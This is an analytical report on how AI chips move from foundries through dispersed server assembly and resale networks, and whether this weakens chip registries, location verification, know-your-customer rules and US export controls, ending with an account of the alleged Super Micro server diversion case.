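# Whether dispersed electronics supply chains undermine compute tracking and chip governance

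## How an AI chip gets from the factory to a data center

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to train or run large AI models and powerful enough to fall under export controls. A handful of factories, mostly in East Asia, make nearly all of these chips. The chips then go to plants that mount them on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. The servers go to data centers in many countries, sometimes through warehouses and dealers. The United States requires a license to export the chips to China and some other countries, and researchers have proposed several ways to track where the chips end up. One worry about all of these proposals is that the electronics trade spans too many countries for anyone to track the chips.

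Three proposals come up most often. A chip registry records each AI chip's identity, owner and location, and is updated whenever the chip changes hands. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a chip seller or cloud provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and how it will use the chips or service.

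*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the usual argument for tracking AI chips. A government that wants to influence AI has to control one of its inputs. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. Few companies make them, and their computing power is easy to measure. A large training run needs thousands of chips, usually in one data center that draws a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. The paper therefore lists an international chip registry among the tools that would let governments see who is in a position to build the most capable systems. It concedes that some dangerous models may need little computing power, and that controls give people a reason to evade them.

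Export controls are a more immediate reason. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), starts from the fact that once a chip leaves the exporter's hands, its holder can resell it, transfer it or build it into a larger cluster. Some of those moves are diversion, meaning that the chip goes to a place, person or use that nobody authorized. Diverted chips weaken the controls now. They would also weaken any later international agreement on AI, because they are hard to trace or reclaim.

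If few companies make the chips, a government can get a good count of those that leave the factory, but this concentration doesn't ensure that it can locate each chip a year later. A chip's location by then depends on the later stages of its journey, which involve many more parties than the early ones.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller of AI chips. Its engineers design the circuits for its data center GPUs, but the company owns no chip factory and, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), uses outside suppliers for every phase of manufacture. The other big designers work in much the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much of the world's chipmaking capacity goes to AI, counts four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, as the largest designers by the components they consume. Epoch AI's *Methodology*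 lists Broadcom as Google's partner, and Marvell and Alchip as partners to Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that develops its Trainium chips.

The next step is fabrication, in which a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia uses Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, but TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity for the advanced 3 and 5 nanometer processes, according to Epoch AI. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC is moving some of it to Arizona, which extends this step to a second country but keeps it within the same company. Kelly, in *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reports that by 2024 TSMC had raised its planned spending in Arizona to $65 billion, and that it has since announced another $100 billion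 over a number of years.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it so that data reaches it fast enough. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply this memory in quantity. It is the most expensive component. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across the four big designers' chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor's share stayed at about 13 or 14%.

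Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that wires them together, then attaches the assembly to a base. TSMC controls essentially all of the world's CoWoS capacity. The main manufacturers of a leading AI chip up to this stage are TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and almost every American-designed chip goes through TSMC's packaging before it can be sold. An authority that wanted a complete count of new AI chips could get most of it from TSMC.

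### Boards, servers and racks

A packaged GPU needs power, cooling and a network connection before it can do any work. A module plant mounts the chip on a circuit board with the parts that regulate its power and connect it to other chips. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" is one such board, with two GPUs and one general-purpose processor. A server plant then fits boards into a metal case with storage, network cards and cooling. For the newest products, the plant finishes by stacking the servers in a cabinet called a rack, cabling them together and testing them as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of this kind, with 72 GPUs.

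Contract manufacturers, which build servers for other companies to sell or use, do this work. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. The wider industry is mostly Taiwanese. According to Kelly, Taiwan's design-and-build manufacturers make 80 to 90% of the world's servers and notebook computers. That figure combines the two products, so the share for AI servers alone could be somewhat higher or lower. Six of these firms, Foxconn, Pegatron, Wistron, Quanta, Compal and Inventec, are known in Taiwan as the "six brothers of electronics", and all six have plants in northern Mexico, according to Mexico News Daily's *US tech giants want AI-related hardware manufactured in Mexico*.

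TrendForce's *Mexico Remains as Key Location for ODMs in Server and AI Production* (2025) reported that the manufacturers assemble complete systems in Mexico and make modules in Southeast Asia. (An ODM, or original design manufacturer, is a contract manufacturer that also does design work.) Tariffs explain much of this arrangement, because finished systems that qualify under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada get better tariff treatment when they enter the American market. Freight probably explains some of the rest, because boards are small and valuable for their weight, while fully cabled racks are difficult and expensive to fly across the Pacific.

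The two jobs are hard to separate. Foxconn announced in 2024 that it would build the world's largest plant for the GB200 superchip, which is a board, in Guadalajara. Kelly also finds that Mexico's exports of server boards and other server parts grew from roughly $2 billion in 2023 to $9.2 billion in 2025. The distinction is still useful for chip tracking because a board that has left a module plant may already carry working AI chips, which are then in someone's custody in a particular country before they become part of a server.

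*Taiwan AI server supply chain expands China footprint* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwanese suppliers are investing more in China, but mainly in components and little in the assembly of full systems. One reason is that export rules make it hard to build AI servers in China, since manufacturers are not allowed to send the chips there. Mexico News Daily, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, was already reporting this difficulty when American companies began asking their Taiwanese suppliers for more capacity in Mexico. Dispersed assembly is therefore partly a result of the export controls that people fear it will undermine.

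### Where server assembly has gone

According to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026), Mexico exported $82.9 billion of computer servers in the first half of 2026, and its server exports over the twelve months to June were 172% higher than in the previous twelve months. They had already grown 211% in 2025. By Kelly's figures, Mexico's exports in the whole customs category that includes servers, laptops and related machines were a little over $85 billion in all of 2025.

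Over the twelve months, 93.9% of those server exports went to the United States, the country that wrote the controls. Assembly can therefore spread to a new country on a very large scale without moving closer to restricted buyers.

The S&P figures cover all computer servers, including many with no AI chip. The remaining 6.1% would still be worth about $5 billion for the half-year if the proportion held, and American buyers can re-export the servers they receive. World trade statistics also count some of the value twice. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the same six months, equal to about a third of its server exports, and these were presumably largely machines or part-built machines for Mexican plants to finish. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not show how much of each system's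 value was added in Mexico.

Taiwan remains the other main supplier of servers to the United States. Mexico sent the United States $46.9 billion of enterprise servers from January to May 2026, according to Channel Insider, just behind Taiwan, and moved ahead in May alone. Channel Insider must be counting a narrower class of machine than S&P, because six months at that pace would fall well short of S&P's $82.9 billion. Mexico now supplies roughly 40% of American imports of servers for AI data centers. *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (Thailand Business News, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Taiwan's trade with the United States had grown so much that it had passed mainland China as a supplier of American imports of all kinds.

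The evidence for the United States covers plants and investment plans but includes no comparable figure for output. Foxconn, Inventec, Wistron and Pegatron announced in 2025 that they would build AI servers in Texas, and the last three had not manufactured in the country before. Kelly estimates that Taiwanese firms' plans for Texas that year total $5.3 billion, but warns that announced investments do not always arrive at the promised size or on time. Some of this investment has arrived. Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary that already made servers across the border in Ciudad Juárez, opened a plant in Socorro, Texas, in September 2026. *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub* (Yu, 2026) describes the plant as part of a move by cloud companies and their suppliers toward North American production. Foxconn is expanding in both the United States and Mexico,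 and *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico* (Tu, 2026) reports that the company still expects to raise its capital spending by more than 30% this year.

AI server output is hardest to track in Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, where no data separates AI servers from other electronics as clearly as the Mexican export series does. *Server ODMs race to expand globally as parts shortages bite* (Lee, 2026) lists all three, along with California, Texas and Taiwan, as places where server makers are adding factories. Taiwanese companies have invested more than $40 billion in Vietnam, by the Vietnamese government's count, but that figure covers every industry. Output from these three countries may not follow the Mexican pattern, since a plant in Malaysia or Thailand may well serve Asian buyers.

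The supply chain could soon change again. *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (Lee, 2026) reports that the United States is pressing Mexico to tighten the rules of origin for AI hardware so that servers contain fewer components from outside North America, particularly from China. Rules of origin cover where a server's parts come from, while export controls cover where the finished server goes, so a server could satisfy either set of rules and break the other.

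### Distributors, resellers and owners

So far, the chip's journey has spread over more countries without involving many more companies. This is dispersed assembly, in which the plants that package chips and build them into servers are spread over many countries. In dispersed distribution, the distributors, resellers, warehouses and buyers that handle finished servers are spread over many countries. Either can happen without the other. Foxconn could open plants in five more countries and sell everything they make to one American cloud company, or a single plant in Taiwan could make all the world's servers and sell them through a thousand dealers in many countries.

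According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy Nvidia's chips directly from Nvidia. Some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which sell complete machines under their own names. Others buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors are wholesalers that supply resellers and rarely sell to the final customer. The big distributors are few, chiefly Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, but there are many resellers, which are mostly small and operate worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the paper trail of every chip through this network is not feasible, and propose tracing a random sample.

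A chip's shipping address can be a warehouse rather than its final destination. In its annual report, Nvidia warns investors that export controls may disrupt a substantial portion of its products, "which are warehoused in and distributed from Hong Kong." The warning comes in a passage about gaming processors, so it may not apply to the largest data center systems.

Nvidia's published accounts do not show how much of the trade runs through small resellers, but they suggest that most of the volume goes through large companies. In its quarterly filing for the period to July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported that three direct customers, meaning companies that buy from Nvidia itself, brought in 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue over six months, or 44% in total. The filing does not name them, and a direct customer may be a contract manufacturer buying for someone else. Nvidia also divides data center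 revenue by final market. About 56% came from "hyperscale" customers, roughly the giant cloud companies, and the other 44% came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Sales through resellers presumably fall mostly in the second group, but so do sales to some very large cloud firms, so that 44% is far too high an estimate of the reseller trade.

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the four largest holders of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google led because of the chips it designs itself. Chips that Google orders for itself and keeps in its own data centers do not pass through resellers.

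Nvidia's revenue figures by country don't show where its chips end up. The company assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and states that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China (with Hong Kong) accounted for only $2.6 billion of $177.8 billion in the half-year, or 1.4%. This is not a measure of the share of chips located there, because a Taiwanese manufacturer that buys GPUs, builds them into servers and ships them to Texas or Jakarta counts as Taiwan either way. Nvidia partly corrects for this in its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026, the year to January 25, where it estimates that 76% of data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for final customers based in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, at most about $10 billion, was for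 final customers in places that the note does not name.

If most AI chips go from a few manufacturers to a few very large buyers, a scheme that deals only with those companies would cover most chips. But it might still miss most of the diversion, because anyone seeking chips for an unauthorized buyer has good reason to go through the many lesser-known companies in the rest of the market.

### What would count as "harder to enforce"

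Critics and defenders of chip controls can talk past each other because "harder to enforce" may mean several things. Three tests separate them.

Coverage is the share of chips that a rule reaches. For a registry, it is the share of existing AI chips with an up-to-date entry. For location verification, it is the share that can respond to a location check. For know-your-customer (KYC) rules, it is the share sold or rented out by someone required to vet the customer.

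Detection is the chance that an authority or a seller finds out when someone diverts a covered chip. A rule can have good coverage but poor detection. For example, a registry that lists every chip would reveal no diversion if owners could file false locations and nobody checked.

The response test concerns the cost and delay of acting on a sign of diversion, whether by stopping a shipment, recovering the goods, cutting off a dealer or bringing a prosecution. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the methods they recommend detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own, so an investigation has to follow. Countries matter most at this stage. They argue that tracking chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical unless the United States has formal arrangements with the government concerned, because investigators would need the company's records and perhaps access to its building.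 Determining which country's law applies is also complicated.

A rule that covers most chips is less effective than its coverage suggests when smugglers can easily find and buy the rest. Suppose a rule covers 90% of chips and catches 80% of the diversion among them. It would catch 72% of all diversion if smugglers picked chips at random, but none if they knew which chips were uncovered and took only those. Real smugglers are somewhere in between, because they have imperfect knowledge and a limited choice of suppliers.

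A mechanism doesn't have to be perfect to pass these tests. Avellar and Grunewald point out that one a determined smuggler can beat may still be worthwhile if beating it costs enough. To judge the effect of dispersion, we should ask whether the same rule would have better coverage, detection or response if the factories, or the dealers, were in fewer countries.

### One server, three routes

A made-up example shows how differently the two kinds of dispersal behave. A handover is any transfer of custody from one company to another, and the country count includes every country where the chip stops. Freight companies are excluded because they would lengthen every route. All the sales are lawful.

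On all three routes, TSMC makes and packages the chip in Taiwan and sends it to a contract manufacturer's module plant in Thailand, which sends the finished board to a second manufacturer's server plant. On the first route, the server plant is in Taiwan and ships the server to a cloud company's data center in Texas. The second route is identical except that the server plant is in Mexico. On the third, the server plant is in Taiwan, but the server goes to a distributor's warehouse in Singapore, then to a reseller in Malaysia, then to a customer with a data center in Indonesia.

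| | Direct sale, server built in Taiwan | Direct sale, server built in Mexico | Sale through a reseller, server built in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers before the server is complete | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Handovers after the server is complete | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Countries in which the chip stops | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Moving the server plant from Taiwan to Mexico adds a country and a customs authority but no company. The firm that ships the finished server still deals directly with the firm that will run it, and a government that wants to know where the server went can ask either of them. Selling through the reseller adds two companies and two countries, all after the server is ready to use. The distributor knows the reseller but may know only what the reseller chose to tell it about the Indonesian customer. A second reseller would add another handover and quite possibly a sixth country. If a server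 builder such as Dell bought the server from the plant and sold it to the distributor, there would be one more sale to record, even if the server made no extra stop.

Dispersed assembly carries some risk of theft because every plant stores valuable chips. Mexico News Daily reports that managers of Taiwanese firms in Mexico say they hire private guards to keep criminal groups from stealing them. But a manufacturer has a motive to report stolen stock, whereas in a dishonest resale the buyer and seller are both satisfied, so neither has a reason to report it, and there is an invoice for the sale.

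Recording errors add up along the longer route. Suppose that each handover of a finished server has a 5% chance of being recorded wrongly or not at all. The records would then be right about the location of 95% of servers after the single handover of a direct sale, about 86% after three handovers, and 81% after four. This calculation treats errors as independent accidents, which understates the risk on the longer route because smugglers look for the resellers with the worst records.

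## Which country's law applies as a chip crosses borders

A country's law usually applies only within its borders, but the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, regulates certain goods wherever they are and whoever owns them. A server that a Malaysian dealer sells to an Indonesian customer can need a US license, even if neither company has ever dealt with an American one. But whether anyone in Malaysia has the power to stop the sale depends mostly on Malaysian law.

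### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The controls are in the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the goods they cover: anything in the United States, including goods in transit; American-origin goods anywhere in the world; foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts; and certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

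A GPU that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan may never enter the United States. A server assembled abroad with these GPUs could also fall outside the US rule on American parts. For most destinations, that rule covers a foreign-made product only if controlled American-origin parts make up more than 25% of its value. In a $300,000 server, the GPUs may account for most of the price, but they presumably don't count as American-origin parts because they were made in Taiwan. The remaining American parts could easily be worth less than the $75,000 threshold.

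The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to foreign-made items produced with American technology. An item can qualify if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology. Testing equipment can count as essential. TSMC's advanced factories use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so it is very hard for a leading AI chip to fall outside the rule.

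The rule has several versions for different classes of goods, and most apply only to certain destinations or buyers. The version for AI chips and computers that contain them applies worldwide. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote much of its chip policy in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An item that falls under the regulations doesn't always need a license. Whether it does depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The license requirement can apply to an export from the United States. It can also apply after the item has left the country, either to a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, or to an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

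Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan and ships it to a plant in Penang, Malaysia, which builds it into a server. BIS treats the shipment to Penang like a reexport, although the chip has never been in the United States. If the plant sells the server to a company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. If the company later sells the server to a buyer in Jakarta, that is a reexport. BIS can require a license at each step, and the last seller has the same duty to get one as the first.

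Dispersed assembly therefore does little to weaken the legal coverage of AI chips. The chip is covered when it leaves TSMC, and the server that contains it is covered whether it is built in Taiwan, Mexico or Malaysia. A reseller several sales down the line still has a legal duty, but a small one may not know it. BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to warn buyers that an item may fall under the direct product rules, but they don't have to use it.

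The principle also has a limit, because a customer can use a chip over the internet without possessing it. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power in this way. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap for large amounts of computing power.

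### The exception for manufacturers

A chip may pass through factories in several countries before anyone can use it, so a strict license requirement would be awkward for the industry. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) is a standing permission that lets chips move between many of these factories without individual licenses.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*, the exception covers development, production and storage, including in warehouses, before the goods go to their final user. The recipient must be a private individual or commercial firm that no government other than the US government wholly owns or controls. For the most powerful chips, BIS must also have approved or authorized the company that designed them. Users of the exception must keep records of the items that enter and leave each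 facility.

The exception does not cover shipments to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It also does not cover shipments whose final recipient, or that recipient's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in one of those places. A Malaysian plant with a parent in Shenzhen would therefore not qualify as the final recipient. The finished goods must also be going to customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, unless BIS has authorized otherwise.

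This wording dates from January 2025. The November 2026 rule keeps the exception but amends the part of the regulations that contains it, so some details may have changed.

The exception covers the production of a server but not its delivery to the final user. TSMC could send chips to the Penang plant without a license, and the plant could ship the finished servers to Texas. The plant could not use the exception to sell the same servers to a cloud company in Penang, because that company would be the final user.

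The license exception is harder to police for warehouses than for factories. A factory usually builds AI servers to order, while a distributor may hold stock before it has a buyer. The exporter must then judge that the goods are ultimately going to permitted customers without knowing who those customers are. BIS doesn't review each shipment in advance, so a false or careless judgment might go unnoticed until after the chips have been shipped onward.

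### The five countries added in November 2026

The exception became much more important on November 19, 2026, when shipments to two of the main assembly countries in Southeast Asia began to need licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement for AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS said the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

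BIS chose the five countries by their risk of diversion, so Mexico is not among them, although it is the largest of the new server assembly locations.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to create a worldwide licensing system with different treatment for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule but did not remove it, so for the next eighteen months the regulations contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS enforced only in part. According to a July 2026 Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS was enforcing the requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some close partners, and for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in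 a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operated. That enforcement policy did not cover a Singaporean reseller with no Chinese parent, but the November rule made that reseller's purchases subject to a license.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the new license in the five countries, as long as the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Thailand more easily than a Thai competitor can. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reported that the exemption could give American cloud firms an advantage in the country and raise data center costs there. The exemption makes some sense for limiting diversion, because American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But it also makes the rule look like trade policy, so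 other governments may be less willing to help enforce it.

The Commerce Department lists consequences it will consider for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, require new licenses for chip exports to them, or downgrade their status in the American control system. It could also temporarily ban exports to the companies and people involved, or place them on the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that need a license to receive specified American-controlled goods. The rule's introduction doesn't define how much evasion amounts to toleration.

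The first visible effect came from Nvidia, which told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reported that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers their orders could not be shipped. It was not yet clear whether the halt was temporary.

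If the report is right, one chip designer, Nvidia, stopped shipments to four countries within about a week, without BIS having to search a warehouse in any of them. This is the strongest evidence so far that a concentrated supply of chips can make up for a dispersed trade in servers. However, the halt only affected orders that had not yet shipped. Nvidia can't recall a server that a reseller already has in stock, and a general halt also stops sales to buyers who intend to obey the rules.

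### Routing by place and by buyer

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened a route for some chips to reach China, but only through the United States. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS can review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. It previously applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

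The route has two performance limits. A chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American export rules, must be below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory, must also be below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

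An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment there before export, although it can test a sample from each batch. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. A seller that had supplied 200,000 chips for American use could send at most 100,000 to China and Macau.

Shipments to China from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must cross the Pacific and come back. The detour costs money, but it brings a dispersed supply chain through a place where American officials can inspect and seize the goods. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is the permitted model, but not where it will be a year later. For that, the rule relies on promises about security and customer screening at the data center in China.

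In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a major shipping hub, to a country group with looser export controls, but kept the license requirement for AI chips unless every recipient is a government agency or an approved company. The exception for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. The approved companies include certain American AI companies and two Emirati ones, which must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status.

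BIS justified the change partly by pointing to the UAE's own export controls and its work with American officials, including an export control officer BIS stations there. Singapore is also a major shipping hub with an export control system, yet its treatment became stricter four months later. Diversion risk may explain the difference, but in the UAE rule BIS also cited military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, so a country's treatment is not a reliable measure of how easily chips are diverted through it.

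The table applies these rules to a few hypothetical buyers. It assumes that the non-Chinese buyers don't rent computing power to Chinese companies.

| Recipient of an AI chip | Does the shipment need an American license? |
|---|---|
| Private plant in Malaysia, building servers for a customer in Texas | No, if it meets the terms of the manufacturing exception |
| American cloud company's data center in Malaysia | No, but the seller must report it |
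| Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, and BIS will normally refuse |
| Filipino cloud company in the Philippines | No |
| UAE company approved for AI chips | No |
| UAE company without approval | Yes |
| Chinese company buying H200s tested in the United States | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Chinese company buying H200s shipped from Taiwan | Yes, and BIS will normally refuse |

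### What Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia can do

American officials can deny a license or put a dealer on the Entity List from Washington. They can also prosecute someone who enters the United States or is extradited there, though extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. But they can't search a warehouse in Singapore or arrest its owner without help from Singaporean authorities, who act under their own law.

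Suppose a dealer buys a server after making a false promise about its destination, then sends it to China without an American license. The dealer has broken American law in the same way whether the server left from Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia, but the authorities in each place would have different grounds for acting.

In Taiwan, breaching American chip controls is reportedly not a crime in itself. Prosecutors would need a Taiwanese offense, such as forging documents or making a false customs declaration. Taiwan's own export controls require permits for goods on a list of strategic high-tech commodities. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the companies that need particular scrutiny, so exporters must get government approval to supply them with listed goods. A dealer who declared a shipment honestly and sold it to an obscure Chinese company might have broken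 American law but left Taiwanese prosecutors with a much weaker case.

Singapore enforces multilateral export controls, but its government has said it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral ones. It still objects to companies using Singapore to evade them. The country's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, transshipment and transit of goods on Singapore's own control list. If a chip under American export controls were not on that list, prosecutors could still use general criminal law, such as the offense of fraud by false representation, which carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

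But a fraud charge depends on deception. It fits a dealer who lied to Dell about where a server was going, since Dell might otherwise have refused the sale. If the supplier knew the truth and sold the server anyway, the charge fits much less well, though American law would cover both sales.

Malaysia has come closest to writing American concerns about chip exports into its own law. In July 2025, its trade ministry announced that the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American-origin AI chips would require a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. Malaysian officials can therefore stop a shipment because it lacks a Malaysian permit, without proving a breach of American rules.

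The permit rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It would not cover a sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur, even though American law treats the same sale as an in-country transfer. People could also disagree about whether a chip has "American origin" if an American company designed it and a Taiwanese factory made it. The ministry presumably meant to include Nvidia's chips, since the rule would control little without them.

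These differences matter most for the response test, because each additional country on a chip's route may add another set of offenses, another customs service and another government to persuade. An American investigator may have to wait for several governments to act before learning where the chip went.

The US government can usually influence the owner of an assembly plant more easily than a reseller. A large contract manufacturer needs American-controlled chips for next year's orders, so a threat to cut off its supply is serious even if local prosecutors do nothing. A reseller set up for a few transactions can close after it has made its money, and if the US government adds it to the Entity List, its owner may simply register another company.

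### Whether country lists just move the trade

A common objection to country lists is that they push diversion to the next country. If Malaysian buyers need a license and Filipino buyers don't, a smuggler can register a company in Manila. Recent experience provides some support for this. TechSpot reports that Chinese AI developers had favored Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia for access to restricted Nvidia hardware, at a time when BIS was not enforcing a general license requirement there. But those countries also had large ports, established electronics firms or fast-growing data center industries, so the gap in the rules may not have been the main attraction.

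The size of the effect depends on how much of the blocked trade moves to other countries. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 chips a month through the five countries and the new licenses block 800. If the smugglers reroute 600 of those chips through other countries, total diversion falls by only 200 chips, or 20%, even though diversion through the five countries falls by 80%. The rule took effect only two weeks ago, so nobody can measure the real proportion yet.

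Defenders of the lists can reply that some controls apply even in unlisted countries. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a license there, so a smuggler has to hide the real owner as well as change the address. The Commerce Department can also list a country that smugglers move to, and its threatened trade measures give that country's government a reason to act before it is listed. Even a delay has some value, because AI chips lose much of their advantage as newer chips arrive.

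The reply is more convincing for data centers than for resellers. A company that wants to run thousands of AI chips in a new country needs a building, a large electricity supply and a good network connection, which can take years to arrange. A reseller may need only a company registration, a bank account and some warehouse space. Listing a country could therefore keep large Chinese-backed data centers from moving quickly but do much less to stop a smuggler who only wants the servers to pass through.

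A worldwide license requirement, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would remove the advantage of moving to an unlisted country. But it would also apply to many buyers in countries with little diversion, and a smuggler could still lie on the application, which BIS would have to distinguish from a larger number of honest ones. Adding countries to a list as smuggling routes shift creates less work, but it only limits diversion if BIS notices the new route and acts before smugglers have moved most of their chips through it.

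## How chips were diverted in the documented cases

Officials need to know how smugglers get chips in order to list the right country in time. The most detailed accounts come from court cases. Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have brought at least six large cases over servers or GPUs that went, or may have gone, to China without a license.

Most of the claims in these cases are allegations. An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and a guilty plea establishes only what that defendant admits, not what anyone else did. Courts can also weaken a case before trial. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers prosecutions of 14 defendants. These have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but a ruling in one case excluded key evidence.

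The most important detail is the point at which the goods left a company that meant to obey the rules. Dispersed assembly would be to blame if chips went missing from factories in Mexico or Malaysia, whereas the weakness would be in the sale if a factory shipped them as ordered to a customer who had lied.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China. The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer." Prosecutors have not charged the company or named it in the indictment, but it has confirmed that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

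In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified in the indictment only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics firm working for Company-1 then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Press reports have identified Company-1 as OBON, according to Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

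Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that the press often misreports as the amount smuggled. At least $510 million worth of servers, all assembled in the United States, allegedly went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the two-year total. The shipments may have been rushed because the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement was due to take effect in mid-May.

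The central false statement was that Company-1 would use the servers itself. As its orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that Liaw and Chang then took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang, they say, worked with Company-1's executives to control what the auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying. Blockport reports that Super Micro paused shipments during an audit in October 2024 and later resumed them, and that shipments rose sharply the following spring.

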